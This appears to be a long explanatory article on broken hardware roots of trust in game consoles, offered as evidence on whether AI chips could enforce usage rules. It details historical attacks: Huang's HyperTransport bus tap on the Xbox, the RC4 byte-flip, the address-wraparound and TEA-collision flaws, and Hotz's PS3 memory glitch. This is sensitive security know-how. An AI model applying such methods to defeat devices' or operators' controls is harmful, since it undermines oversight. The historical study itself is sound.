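# Broken hardware roots of trust in game consoles and trusted computing

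## What a hardware root of trust is and what console makers needed from it

A hardware root of trust is the small amount of circuitry and permanent code that a device relies on without checking, and everything else in the device depends on it. NIST, the US government's standards agency, briefly defines it in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Since 2001, console makers have used roots of trust to stop buyers from running software the makers have not approved. Twenty-five years of attacks on those consoles have tested, more generally, whether a chip can enforce its maker's rules against the person who holds it.

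Some people now propose that AI chips enforce rules on their own use. Those chips would be in buildings their buyers control, as consoles are, so the history of console security is evidence about whether chips could enforce such rules.

### The building blocks

When a processor powers on, its circuitry makes it fetch its first instruction from a fixed address. In a secured device, that address is in the boot ROM. The factory builds the boot ROM's code into the silicon, and normally nobody can change it afterwards. An attacker cannot overwrite it, but the maker also cannot fix mistakes in it on units already sold. Designers keep this code short because it takes up silicon on every chip. Most of a console's software is stored in flash memory or on a disk, where an owner with the right tools can rewrite it.

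The basic tool for detecting such rewriting is the hash, a short number that a fixed algorithm computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common algorithm, always produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file changes about half of them, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash (trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts). A device can compute the hash of its software and compare it with the expected value. On its own, this check catches accidental changes but not deliberate ones, because an attacker who can rewrite the software can also rewrite an expected hash stored beside it. To protect the expected hash, the designer needs a key.

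One option is a shared secret key, where the same number is used both to seal a file and to check the seal. The arithmetic is fast and the code is compact, but a console that can check a seal contains everything its owner needs to forge one. Huang (2002) observed in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, a memo he wrote at MIT after taking apart an Xbox, that managing shared keys becomes especially difficult when the receiving party (here, the customer) is not trusted.

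The other option is a pair of linked keys. The maker keeps the private one, the signing key, and puts the public one in every device. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. To sign a program, the maker computes its hash *h* and then the signature *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, which is the remainder when *h*^*d* is divided by *n*. The device computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which equals *h* if the signature is genuine, and compares the result with its own hash of the program. (Real systems also pad the hash in a standard way before signing.) The known way to get *d* from *n* and *e* is to factor *n* into primes, which is impractical when *n* is large enough. An owner who read every bit in the console would therefore still be unable to sign anything. Software without a valid signature from the maker is called unsigned code.

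Huang (2002) drew the procedure as a single decision in *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, the slides for a conference talk that August. If the two hashes match, the program runs; otherwise, it is rejected. A second version of the diagram added modified operating-system code, which can bypass the decision. The code that makes the decision must therefore also be checked before it runs, as must the code that checks it.

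A chain of trust is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the next before running it. Secure boot is a start-up that refuses to run any stage that fails its check. The chain begins with the boot ROM, which has to be trusted because no earlier stage can check it.

Signatures do not expire. If version 3 of the console's software has a serious flaw that version 4 fixes, an attacker can reinstall version 3 because its signature is still valid. This attack is called rollback. Makers counter it with fuses, which are bits in the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Each release carries a version number, and an update that fixes a serious flaw also blows a fuse. The start-up code rejects any release whose number is lower than the count of blown fuses. Fuses also store keys and factory settings, such as whether the chip's debugging connections still work.

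Witchel says in *Security*, a University of Texas lecture that uses the Xbox as its example, that a chain of trust gets a system into a known good state at startup, but that this is often not enough to keep it secure while it runs. A correctly signed game still reads files that the owner can edit, such as saved games. If the game handles a malformed file badly, the owner may be able to make it execute instructions hidden in that file. A hypervisor, a small, highly privileged program that runs beneath the operating system, limits the damage. It confines the operating system and controls which parts of memory may run as code, so an attacker who has taken over a game, or even the operating system, still cannot freely run unsigned code. Designs for ordinary PCs put more emphasis on attestation (a signed statement by a device about the software it is running) and sealed storage (encryption that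 the device undoes only when it is running specified software).

### A start-up in three stages

A simplified console has a boot ROM, a loader and an operating system. When the owner turns it on, the processor starts by running the boot ROM. The boot ROM copies the loader from flash memory into memory inside the processor chip, where outsiders cannot easily alter it between being checked and being run. It then hashes the copy, verifies the signature with the public key, and compares the loader's version number with the value in the fuses. The processor runs the loader if every check passes and halts otherwise.

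The loader then sets up the main memory, reads in the operating system, makes the same checks on it and starts it. Each time the owner launches a game, the operating system verifies the game's signature before letting it run.

Witchel explains why the Xbox used a loader between the boot ROM and the operating system. The most compact check a boot ROM can make is to compare software with one fixed hash. A hash in permanent code cannot change, so if the ROM checked the operating system this way, the maker could never update that system. Instead, the ROM can check a small loader that never changes, and the loader has room for a more flexible check of the software that follows.

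Each stage checks only the one after it. The operating system could not usefully check the loader, because a compromised loader could alter the operating system before starting it. The effect of a skipped check therefore depends on where in the chain it happens.

If the boot ROM skips its check of the loader, the owner can write to flash memory a substitute loader that starts any operating system, and then supply an operating system that runs any game. The maker's loader and operating system still contain their checks, but neither is running, so the one skipped check also disables the other two. The maker cannot fix consoles already sold, because any update would go into storage that the owner controls and would depend on a boot ROM that no longer rejects anything.

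If the boot ROM works but the loader skips its check of the operating system, the owner can again run whatever he likes. This time, though, the maker can send out a corrected loader and blow a fuse so that the boot ROM rejects the faulty one. The fix arrives as an update, so an owner can avoid it by keeping his console offline. If instead the operating system wrongly accepts a single game, the owner gains one unsigned program with a game's privileges. The hypervisor, if there is one, may contain it, and an ordinary update closes the gap.

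The earlier in the boot process a failure occurs, the more of the system it exposes and the harder it is to repair. According to the abstract of the 2026 RE//verse talk *Hacking the Xbox One*, Microsoft made every layer of the console except the boot ROM disposable, from the games to the hypervisor and firmware, so that breaking one version would not compromise the next.

### Why a console is an unusually hard case

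Console makers tested cartridges and discs before they began checking signatures on programs. *Breaking the console*, a history of the field by the embedded-systems engineer Prado, describes the Atari 2600 of 1977 as having no protection, so it ran any cartridge with the right wiring. The Nintendo Entertainment System of 1985 had a chip that exchanged a sequence of bits with a matching chip in each licensed cartridge, and reset the machine once a second if the two fell out of step. The scheme had no secret key and depended on outsiders not learning the procedure, but a subsidiary of Atari built a working clone of the chip. The first PlayStation checked the disc for a signal that home CD writers could not reproduce, but small circuits soldered to the board, known as modchips, soon supplied the signal instead. Neither console checked the program itself, so an owner who got past the test could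 run anything. The original Xbox was among the first major home consoles to check the code.

Makers cared this much because of how they earn their money. In his August 2002 slides, Huang put Microsoft's loss at $100 to $200 on every Xbox. Microsoft then made about $7 on each game from another publisher and three to four times as much on each of its own. Huang reckoned that a customer had to buy about 20 games, over $1,000 worth, before Microsoft broke even. His own figures, with one Microsoft game sold for every two from others, give between 7 and 17 games, so 20 looks cautious. Microsoft never recovered its loss on a customer who copied games or bought the subsidised machine to use as a cheap Linux computer. Huang listed both among the things the security had to prevent, along with cheating in online play and running Xbox games on an ordinary PC.

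Accounts differ on how widespread the subsidy is. Lori Wright, a Microsoft vice president, testified in 2021 that "we sell the consoles at a loss", according to GeekWire's *Epic v. Apple trial reveals Microsoft never made money off Xbox hardware*. Apple asked the court to find her not credible because she had produced no documents to support the claim. Axios's *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021) reported a 2019 Microsoft analysis that put Sony's hardware at a 34% loss late in the PlayStation 4's life and Nintendo's at a 6% profit. More recently the subsidy has shrunk. By November 2026 a PlayStation 5 cost $150 more than at its launch and an Xbox Series X $300 more, according to TechRadar's *Every price rise this generation has been a test*, and the head of Sony's games business told investors that it does not intend to sell hardware "at significant losses",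 the Miami Herald reported. Console makers have a motive to lock their machines even without a subsidy, because they take a standard 30% of other companies' game sales. Nintendo had that income to protect even while its hardware made money.

PC security protects the owner from outsiders, but in this business the owner is the attacker, as Tony Chen of Microsoft explained in a 2019 talk on the Xbox One. According to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, an account of the talk by the firmware company 3mdeb, Microsoft concluded that it could trust only the processor chip, because the chip's features were too small to modify at a sensible price. The designers distrusted everything outside the chip, including the flash memory, the disk drives and the main memory, and assumed that an attacker had a probe on every pin. Main memory had to be included because an owner who can fit a circuit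 between the processor and its memory can use it to present genuine code during the check and different code afterwards, an attack that Huang had already sketched in 2002.

The owner can also repeat an attack as often as they like. A bank card locks after a few wrong PINs, and a server's operators can see a thousand failed logins, but a console with no network connection can fail to start thousands of times overnight without its maker knowing. Makers could build consoles to disable themselves when they detect tampering, but this would also disable some honest customers' consoles, and Huang, who considered the idea, noted that it would probably lead to more factory rejects and repairs.

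Console makers also sell many identical machines, which makes them vulnerable to a class break, one that works on every device of the same design. The economics of such a break heavily favour the attacker. Nintendo had sold 155.92 million Switch consoles by the end of March 2026, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 19.86 million, Switch tops 155.92 million* (2026). If somebody spent a million dollars finding a flaw common to all those consoles, the research would cost less than one cent per machine.

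This complicates Microsoft's target. By 3mdeb's account, the company wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. That is a sensible figure for what one owner would pay to modify one console, but it does not limit what a hobbyist, a university laboratory or a modchip business might spend on finding the method. After a class break, the owner pays only to repeat it. In the abstract of another talk that year, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) wrote that every console since the first Atari had fallen to piracy, though he held that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had ended the run.

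### What has to hold

A root of trust works in these conditions only if the secrets inside the device stay secret, the permanent code contains no errors, the signing key stays private, and the chip executes instructions correctly.

Console makers that use signatures still have to worry about secrets inside the device, because consoles also carry keys for decrypting games and system software. In his MIT memo, Huang advised assuming that users will eventually learn any secret shipped in hardware, perhaps quickly. If every console holds the same secret, an owner who extracts it from one console has the secret for all of them.

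The code in a boot ROM has to be correct when the chip is made because it can't be changed afterward. Errors in games and operating systems are common, but makers can tolerate them because they can release updates and use fuses to block the old versions. The risk of an unfixable error grows with everything the boot ROM has to do. Even a convenience such as a repair mode adds code that handles input from whoever is holding the machine.

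The signing key stays with the maker, so it is the one item the attacker does not physically hold. He may still get it from a careless or disloyal employee, or calculate it if the maker's signing method reveals enough information. This is worse than an ordinary leak because devices with the matching public key permanently built in will then accept the attacker's signed software as if it were the maker's.

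A root of trust also depends on the processor executing its code faithfully, a condition that people outside the field seldom think of. Every check described above ends in a comparison and a branch that stops start-up if the hashes differ. A glitch, which is a brief disturbance to the chip's power, clock or reset signal, can make the processor skip an instruction or carry it out wrongly. If this happens at the branch, start-up continues with software that failed the check. Engineers call this technique fault injection. It can work even when every key is safe and the code has no bugs for the maker to fix.

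The next five sections each cover one console: the original Xbox, the PlayStation 3, the Nintendo Switch, the Xbox 360 and the Xbox One. At least one of the four conditions failed on each.

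## The original Xbox and the secret key hidden in its chipset

Microsoft had less than two years to produce its first console, so it used PC parts. The Xbox went on sale in November 2001 with a 733 MHz Intel processor, an Nvidia graphics chip, a hard disk and a cut-down version of Windows 2000. Without protection, it would have run Linux or copied games as readily as any PC. To prevent this, Microsoft relied on 512 bytes of permanent code in one of the support chips, which contained a key identical in every console. About three months after the launch, a graduate student read the key off the circuit board. Other people then found that the code's test using the key had never worked.

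### What Microsoft fitted into 512 bytes

*17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) reconstructs Microsoft's reasoning behind the design one decision at a time, and cost comes up in nearly every one. Michael Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, a group of volunteers who wanted to use the console as a computer, and he inferred most of that reasoning from the finished product.

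The Xbox stored the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in a flash chip. Starting the processor from flash, as a PC normally does, would have been insecure because an owner could rewrite the chip, swap it for another, or override it with a second chip. The factory used this same override to program blank flash chips after soldering them to the board, which was cheaper than programming them beforehand.

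The first instructions therefore had to come from a boot ROM, and Microsoft had to choose a chip to put it in. The processor would have been the safest place, because the code would never have crossed a visible wire, but Microsoft would have needed a custom processor instead of Intel's cheap standard one. Nvidia was already making a custom southbridge for the console (the chip that connects a PC's disks, USB ports and flash memory to the rest of the machine), so the boot ROM went there. Its instructions had to travel over wires on the surface of the board, first to the northbridge, the chip with the graphics and memory circuits, and then to the processor. A former Microsoft employee confirmed to Steil that the developers thought nobody could eavesdrop on the first connection, a very fast one called HyperTransport.

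Permanent memory in the southbridge was expensive, so the boot ROM got only 512 bytes, too little for code that verifies RSA signatures. Steil explains that Microsoft therefore had the boot ROM check only a small loader in flash, where there was room for the code that verified the kernel.

When the owner turned the console on, the boot ROM first had to get the memory working. This was harder than usual because Microsoft had bought cheap memory chips, some of them unstable at their full rated speed, so the console had to test its memory and slow it down until it passed. Steil estimated that code to do this and also decrypt and check the loader would have needed at least 2 KB. To save space, the engineers put an interpreter in the boot ROM and its list of commands in flash. The interpreter was a small program that read simple commands from the list and carried them out one by one. The boot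 ROM had no room for code to decrypt the list, and checking the list against a fixed hash would have stopped Microsoft from changing the commands for later versions of the hardware. The Xbox therefore began every start-up by running unchecked commands from a chip that the owner could rewrite. As a precaution, the interpreter blocked commands that would read the boot ROM or switch it off.

Next the boot ROM decrypted the loader, which was about 24 KB, with RC4, a cipher that takes only about 150 bytes of code. The boot ROM also contained the 128-bit key. To save the space a separate hash would have taken, the engineers used the decryption itself as the integrity test. The boot ROM compared four bytes near the end of the decrypted loader with a fixed value and stopped if they differed. If they matched, the processor ran the loader, which decrypted and verified the kernel, and the kernel verified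 Microsoft's RSA signature on each game.

A signing key that never left Microsoft protected the games, but the boot ROM depended on a secret key that Microsoft shipped to every customer. This secret key was part of the pattern the factory used to make the southbridge, so changing it was slow and expensive, as Huang noted in his August 2002 slides.

### How Huang read the key

Huang was finishing a doctorate on supercomputer design when he opened his Xbox. In *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, a running log kept under his nickname, he described removing the flash chip, copying its contents and posting them online. Microsoft phoned within 12 hours, and he took them down. The last 512 bytes of the chip, where the processor should have started, held plausible start-up code with its own cipher and key, but decrypting the rest of the chip with them produced noise. Huang then filled all 512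 bytes with instructions that do nothing, and the console still started normally. The processor was evidently getting its first instructions from somewhere else, and he concluded that they came from the southbridge.

In his MIT memo, Huang called the code in flash a decoy, "cleverly designed to thwart" anyone who read the chip. Steil later said it was a very old version of the boot ROM code that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident, and that nobody seemed to have looked at the finished image before the consoles shipped. Steil's explanation fits the evidence better. Unlike the real code, the old code had a cipher that suited the integrity test, and somebody writing a decoy would have had little reason to take that trouble. Huang used the old code as a template when he reconstructed the real code.

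Huang considered several ways to get the hidden code, including reading it from the southbridge itself. This meant stripping six or seven layers of metal and using an electron microscope, and he expected an outside laboratory to charge around $10,000. In his 2003 book, *Hacking the Xbox*, he recalled hoping that Nvidia had put the code in the top metal layer, which is the cheapest to correct and coarse enough to see with an ordinary microscope. He opened the chip but did not find the code there.

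The processor had a debugging port, which might have let Huang step through the start-up one instruction at a time, but Microsoft had disabled it with a connection underneath the processor. Huang estimated that a processor socket alone would cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, and Intel kept most of the port's commands secret. Tapping the main memory meant attaching probes to 128 data lines, through four adapters at about $600 each, and the key might not appear there. In fact, the boot ROM kept the key out of main memory. The bus between the processor and the northbridge had at least 64 data lines, and Huang doubted that he could tap so many without disturbing the signals.

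That left HyperTransport, the bus Microsoft's developers had thought too fast to tap. It had only ten signals to capture, which ran side by side across the board, some with printed labels. The data were unencrypted and followed a published specification. Commercial analysers for the bus cost more than $25,000 and also needed a high-end logic analyser to drive them. Huang designed a small board that cost $33 to make and soldered onto the lines. He connected it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. He already had one from his thesis work and estimated that a suitable new one would cost about $50.

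The job took three weeks of spare time, including five days of waiting for the board. Steil thought Huang's skill and his use of MIT's hardware laboratory were also important. Still, the method did not depend on rare equipment, and in 2025 researchers tapped the memory buses of server processors with their own homemade boards.

The recording contained data but no addresses. Huang set aside whatever also appeared in the flash chip and assembled the rest into the boot ROM's code. He could see that the code used RC4, but not which 16 bytes were the key, so he had a program try every 16-byte sequence in the recording until one decrypted the loader into data that did not look random.

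MIT's lawyers disowned Huang's project, but the staff of his laboratory published the memo in May 2002, and Microsoft gave what Huang called a "grudging thumbs up".

Encrypting the bus would have stopped the eavesdropping, but good encryption would have kept the bus busy almost constantly, whereas Huang saw data on it less than 10% of the time. This would have raised the bus's power consumption more than tenfold. A single wrong bit could also have corrupted a long stretch of data. Huang recommended treating every bus as untrusted and having the boot ROM verify a signature instead. The console would still have been open to attack while the boot ROM was outside the processor. Huang's slides describe how precisely timed pulses on the bus could replace the processor's first instruction, before any check had begun.

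*JTAG Hacking the Original Xbox 2023* (2023) describes how a researcher at the security company RET2 eventually used the debugging port to read the same 512 bytes. He fitted a custom circuit board between the processor and the motherboard, having paid $40 for five of them with shipping. He also needed a professional debugger. These cost between $9,000 and $40,000 in the early 2000s, but now sell second-hand for $25 to $75 because companies no longer want them. Microsoft's precaution had made using the port too expensive for Huang in 2002.

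### Why the integrity test tested nothing

Some ciphers feed the data they have just processed into the calculation for the next piece. If somebody changes one byte of a file encrypted this way, the bytes after it decrypt to garbage. Four correct bytes near the end are then good evidence that nobody has altered what comes before them, since garbage would match by chance only about once in four billion times. Microsoft's test relied on this feedback, and the old code left in flash used it. In his log, Huang transcribed that code as a modified RC4 with feedback, although Steil calls it RC5, a different cipher. The boot ROM that Microsoft shipped, however, used ordinary RC4, which has no feedback.

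RC4 uses the key to generate a long series of unpredictable bytes, the keystream, and combines each one with a byte of the file by XOR. This operation compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Applying the same keystream byte a second time restores the original. If *p* is a byte of the loader, *k* the keystream byte at that position and *c* the encrypted byte in flash, then

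*c* = *p* ⊕ *k* and *p* = *c* ⊕ *k*.

The keystream depends only on the key and the byte's position, so changing one encrypted byte changes only the corresponding byte of the decrypted loader.

Suppose that the loader compares two values and then runs the instruction 75 in hexadecimal (base 16), which makes an Intel processor jump if the values differ. If the keystream byte at that position is A3, the flash chip contains 75 ⊕ A3 = D6. An attacker changes D6 to D7. The console now computes D7 ⊕ A3 = 74, which means "jump if the values are equal", so a loader that would have rejected an altered kernel now accepts it. The rest of the loader decrypts as before, and the four bytes near the end still match.

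The attacker does not need the key for this but must know or guess where the branch is. The test could detect only a wrong key or damage to the four bytes themselves. xboxdevwiki's *Boot Process*, a technical reference by hobbyists, reproduces the relevant code, which XORs one byte at a time and then makes a single comparison.

The mistake was easy to miss. In August 2002, months after reading the code, Huang still told a conference of cryptographic engineers that one change to the encrypted loader would corrupt everything after it. According to Steil, other people noticed the error soon after Huang published. Steil thought Microsoft had replaced one cipher with the other without realising which properties of the cipher the test depended on.

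The shared key was a separate failure. Anyone who had it could write a new loader, put the expected four bytes in the right place and encrypt the result, and every Xbox would run it. A feedback cipher would not have prevented this, because Huang could have read its key off the bus just as easily. Keeping the key secret would also not have stopped attackers from editing single bytes. A cryptographic hash of the loader, stored in the boot ROM, would have prevented both attacks without needing a secret, but Microsoft had left no room for one.

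Modchips soon appeared with an altered loader that changed the kernel in memory so that the console accepted copied discs and unsigned games. The first modchips needed 31 soldered connections. Later ones needed only nine, because they used the same override that the factory had used to program blank flash chips.

### A failed test that started the attacker's code

The Linux developers, whose discoveries also helped hobbyists and pirates, did not want to put Microsoft's key into software they gave away, so they looked for a way to start the console without it. A hacker known only as visor found one in the routine that ran when the integrity test failed.

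This routine had to switch off the boot ROM, so that nobody could read it from the idle console, and halt the processor. It couldn't halt the processor first, because nothing would then be running to switch off the ROM. But if it switched off the ROM first, its own next instruction would disappear and the processor would carry on into flash, where an attacker might have left code. Microsoft's engineers therefore put the switch-off instruction at the end of the processor's address space. They expected the processor to hit an error and stop when it tried to continue past the highest address.

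AMD processors stop at the top of memory, but Intel processors wrap round to address zero and keep going. Intel designed them this way so that computer makers could put start-up code at the bottom of memory. According to the slides for Steil's December 2005 talk, all the Xbox prototypes had AMD processors, and Microsoft changed to Intel at the last minute. Steil concluded that nobody had retested the routine.

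Address zero is in ordinary memory, and the unchecked set-up commands could write to it. An attacker could put an instruction there that pointed to their own code in flash, then make the loader fail its test. When the console detected the bad loader, it ran its error routine and then started the attacker's program.

The interpreter's own safeguards were also flawed. It tried to block the command that switched off the boot ROM by checking for one exact address, but the hardware ignored seven bits of that address, so 127 other addresses operated the same switch. In an addendum to his memo, Huang reported that the set-up commands could be used to bypass the entire security mechanism, and credited visor with the discovery. He suggested that Microsoft could hash the commands or build them into the boot ROM. Either remedy would have needed a much larger boot ROM and made the commands harder to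 change later.

### The replacement chip

Microsoft responded to Huang's work by changing the boot ROM. This meant changing the southbridge and scrapping thousands of the chips that Nvidia had already made. Hobbyists called the new consoles version 1.1.

It is hard to say what this cost. Nvidia's quarterly report to the American financial regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2002), gives a write-down of about $21 million on certain Xbox processors and PC chipsets. Nvidia's chief executive attributed $7 million of the quarter's write-offs to the Xbox, according to Game Developer's *Nvidia Posts Smaller Q2 Profit* (2002). The Register's *Nvidia takes Xbox write-off hit* (2002) took the write-off as a sign that the console was selling badly. But Steil's slides quote an unnamed speaker who blamed it on chips that became obsolete when Microsoft "transitioned to a new security code (by way of the MIT hacker)".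 The new code probably accounts for some of the $7 million, but no source gives the amount.

The new boot ROM had a different RC4 key and an additional integrity check. The engineers had only a few bytes to spare, so they built a hash from the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), a cipher with very short code. A common way to make a hash from a cipher is to cut the file into pieces, use each piece in turn as the cipher's key, and take the final output as the hash. This is safe only if different keys give different results, and with TEA they sometimes give the same one.

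John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner had published this weakness in 1996. TEA adds one 32-bit part of the key to one number and a second part to another number, then combines the two sums by XOR. If an attacker flips the top bit of both parts, each sum changes only in its top bit, because there is no higher bit to carry into, and the XOR cancels the two changes. A 128-bit key contains two such pairs, and the attacker can flip the top bits in either pair or both, so every TEA key has three others that work identically.

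When pieces of the loader serve as the key, an attacker can flip a pair of bits in the loader without changing its hash. Steil and his colleagues saw that they could use this to redirect a jump in the loader to their own code.

Two weeks after version 1.1 consoles appeared, the Xbox Linux Project had extracted the whole of the new boot ROM by a method easier than tapping a bus. Intel's processors still had a compatibility feature, devised by IBM in 1984 for old programs, that forces one bit of every memory address to zero. When the group activated this feature at start-up, the processor fetched its first instruction from an address one megabyte too low, which was in ordinary flash memory. The boot ROM was still switched on, so code in flash could copy it out. The group kept the method secret until 2005, when the Xbox 360 was replacing the original console.

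Visor's flaw was also still present. Steil argued that Microsoft had acted too quickly and should have waited two months and audited its code. Microsoft did close the hole in the interpreter, by making the console crash if the processor entered the region where the boot ROM had been. It never fixed the remaining flaws, which would have required scrapping another stock of southbridges. The last version of the Xbox moved the kernel from flash into permanent memory, but modchips still worked because it used the same southbridge with the same override.

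"Security vs. Money" is the first of the 17 mistakes Steil listed. In his view, a security system is either effective or not, and a company that economises on one wastes what it spends. Huang was less absolute. He compared Sony's protection for PlayStation games to a locked front door, which deters most people even though a burglar could easily get in through a window. Cheap modchips defeated that protection, yet people went on buying games. By this standard, the Xbox's start-up checks had some value even after 2002, since an owner still had to open the console and fit something to get past them. The Linux developers then found flaws that made this unnecessary.

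### Saved games, fonts and old versions

The Xbox Linux Project found no mistake in the kernel's RSA check on games, which used code Microsoft had taken from Windows 2000. But correctly signed games still had to read saved games, which Xbox owners could keep on memory cards that were more or less standard USB storage. Many games copied text from the saved file, such as the player's name, without checking its length. An overlong name overwrote neighbouring memory, causing the processor to execute instructions hidden in the file.

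On an ordinary PC, exploiting a flaw in a game would have given an attacker only the game's privileges. Steil pointed out that every game on the Xbox ran with full kernel privileges, probably for a small gain in speed. A flaw in any one game therefore gave an attacker control of the whole machine.

The group had a working attack in January 2003. It contacted Microsoft, hoping to keep the attack secret in exchange for an approved way to run Linux. Microsoft ignored it, and the group published the attack in July. The published version included measures to make it harder to use for running copied games.

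An owner still had to load the saved game every time he wanted to run unsigned code. He could avoid this by attacking the dashboard, the menu program that appeared when there was no disc in the drive. Microsoft had signed the dashboard and stored in it the hashes of the sound and graphics files it loaded from the hard disk, but had left out two font files, and the code that read the fonts had a flaw. Without opening the case, an owner could load a doctored saved game once to replace the fonts, and from then on the console would run unsigned code whenever he turned it on.

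Microsoft then tried to replace the flawed dashboard, sending a corrected version to existing consoles over Xbox Live, its online service, and installing it on new ones. Owners put the old dashboard back, since its signature was still valid. Microsoft then released a new kernel that blocked the old dashboard. The Linux developers found the same flaw in a second signed program, which managed the Xbox Live settings, and gave it the dashboard's file name so that the console would start it instead. Microsoft blocked that program too. The flaw was also in a third program, an updater on the disc of every game that supported Xbox Live. Microsoft had to leave the updater unblocked because those games ran it each time they started, and blocking it would have stopped customers from playing games they had bought.

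Steil called this "The Fixing Odyssey" and blamed Microsoft for fixing the programs one at a time. A thorough search at the start would have spared the company some futile updates. It would also have turned up the updater, which was on discs that customers already owned and Microsoft could no longer change.

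## The PlayStation 3 and the recovery of Sony's signing keys

Nobody ever obtained the key Microsoft used to sign Xbox games, but hackers calculated several of Sony's PlayStation 3 signing keys from the signatures on Sony's own software. The PlayStation 3, launched in November 2006, was much better protected than the original Xbox, and hackers needed more than three years to make serious progress. Sony's worst mistake was in how it produced its signatures, not in the console itself.

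### Isolated cores and a chain of loaders

Most of what outsiders know about the design comes from *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (Bushing, Sven and colleagues, 2010), a talk by the hacker group fail0verflow, which had earlier hacked Nintendo's Wii. The group gave the talk on 29 December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hackers' conference in Berlin.

The console's processor, IBM's Cell, combined one general-purpose core with eight smaller ones, each with 256 KB of its own memory. The main core could normally read a small core's memory, or stop the small core and inspect it, but not when the small core was in isolation mode. In this mode, the hardware loaded a program into the small core, decrypted and verified it, and then closed off all of the core's memory except 8 KB for passing messages. Sony ran its checking and decrypting programs this way so that an attacker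 who had taken over the main core would still not see the keys.

Software on the PlayStation 3's main core ran at three levels of privilege, with games at the lowest, the operating system (GameOS) above them, and a hypervisor at the highest. The original Xbox, in contrast, had given every game full control.

Start-up alternated between the two kinds of core. The loader bootldr ran first, on a small core, and decrypted lv0, the first code for the main core. Another loader, metldr, only loaded other loaders. There was one for the hypervisor, one for GameOS and one for games, and each decrypted and verified its own kind of file. Every file had a signature and a set of hashes, so changing a single bit made verification fail.

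Sony could update everything in this chain except bootldr and metldr, which it had encrypted at the factory with a key unique to each console. These two loaders were therefore as permanent as a boot ROM, and everything else in the chain depended on them.

Sony used a signed revocation list, rather than fuses, to prevent rollback. The loaders had to refuse the old versions it named. The list was in flash memory, so an owner with the right equipment could restore an older list along with the older software. The earliest stages could not consult a list. For those stages, the console read the start-up files from flash twice, first to run them and then to verify them. Bushing and colleagues pointed out that an owner could supply the old version for the first read and the current one for the second.

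### OtherOS and Hotz's glitch

Sony at first let owners install Linux through an option called OtherOS, and sponsored the work of adapting Linux to the console. *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked* (Lawson, 2010) explained that the hypervisor kept Linux away from some of the hardware, including the graphics chip. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS, saying it wanted to save the cost of supporting the option. Fail0verflow later got Linux running on the slim model with little change to the code. The hardware was evidently no obstacle, although testing and support would still have cost Sony something.

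*Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) argued that OtherOS had until then removed the main reason to attack the console, and that George Hotz began work on it because the slim model lacked OtherOS. Commenters on the article disputed that this was his motive. Hotz was already known for unlocking the iPhone. *PS3 hacked, public release soon?* (Martin, 2010) reported that he spent five weeks on the PlayStation 3. Hackaday's *PS3 hacked* (24 January 2010) reported that he could read and write memory the hypervisor was supposed to protect.

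Hotz started from Linux on an older PlayStation 3. A program must request memory from the hypervisor, which records the grant in a page table, a list of the memory each program may access. When the program releases the memory, the hypervisor deletes the entry. Hotz requested memory, released it, and at that moment disrupted the signals between the processor and its memory chips, so the deletion never reached the memory. The hypervisor now treated the block as free, but the old entry still let Linux read and write it.

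Hotz then had the hypervisor create a new address space, which needs its own page table. With luck, the hypervisor put the table in the block it had marked as free. Linux could still edit that block, so Hotz added a table entry for the hypervisor's own memory and took control of the hypervisor.

The hypervisor's code relied on its writes to memory arriving, which was reasonable unless someone interfered with the wires. Lawson concluded that the attack was quite difficult to defend against, according to Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit*.

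Hotz's exploit was not much use in practice. It needed awkward hardware and often failed, and Bushing and colleagues recalled that hardly anyone knew what to do with the hypervisor code it exposed. It also did not compromise the isolated cores. When Hotz released his code that week, a Hackaday reader posted a statement insisting that the root key "cannot be extracted by any software or hardware means", but Hotz published the key within a year.

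Sony reacted more strongly than the attack seemed to warrant. In April 2010, firmware 3.21 removed OtherOS from the older consoles as well. Owners could refuse the update, but then they lost the online features. Fail0verflow thought removing OtherOS was a bad misjudgement, because the people who used it were the ones best able to attack the console.

### A dongle that needed only GameOS

In August 2010 an Australian company, OzMods, announced PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that let owners run copied games and unsigned code. Hobbyists then worked out how the dongle operated and reproduced its function on other devices. Steil remarked that this reversed the usual order, in which hobbyists found a method and companies then sold it.

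The dongle imitated a hub with several USB devices attached. GameOS read each device's description of itself twice, once to learn its length and once to copy it in full. One of the imitation devices gave a different length the second time, which GameOS did not handle correctly. It wrote data outside the memory it had set aside, which led it to run a program that another imitation device had delivered.

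A hypervisor ought to contain this kind of failure, but Sony's would mark any memory as executable at GameOS's request, without checking whether the contents were signed. Bushing and colleagues concluded that IBM and Sony had the wrong kind of hypervisor, one designed to run several operating systems side by side rather than to provide security. The hypervisor's own code and the isolated cores were still intact, but a pirate didn't have to break either to copy a game to the hard disk and alter GameOS to run it from there. The speakers reckoned that breaking 20% of the security was enough to do everything Sony wanted to prevent.

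After Sony fixed the USB flaw, owners used its repair process to return to the earlier firmware. Sony's service centres put consoles into a service mode with a USB device that authenticated itself using a secret key also stored in the console. Hackers who controlled GameOS extracted the key and made their own devices. One of Sony's signed service programs had also leaked, and it could install older firmware because it didn't compare version numbers when reinstalling the system software.

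### Getting inside the isolated cores

Fail0verflow used the USB flaw to replace GameOS with their own program, AsbestOS, which could start Linux or let a PC control the console over a network. From the PC, they could experiment with the isolated cores. They first discovered that they could read Sony's software without the keys, because the loaders would decrypt any of Sony's program files and return the result to whoever controlled the main core. The hard disk had a similar weakness. Sony had encrypted every sector in the same way, so an owner could copy an encrypted sector over part of a stored film, play the film, and get the sector decrypted.

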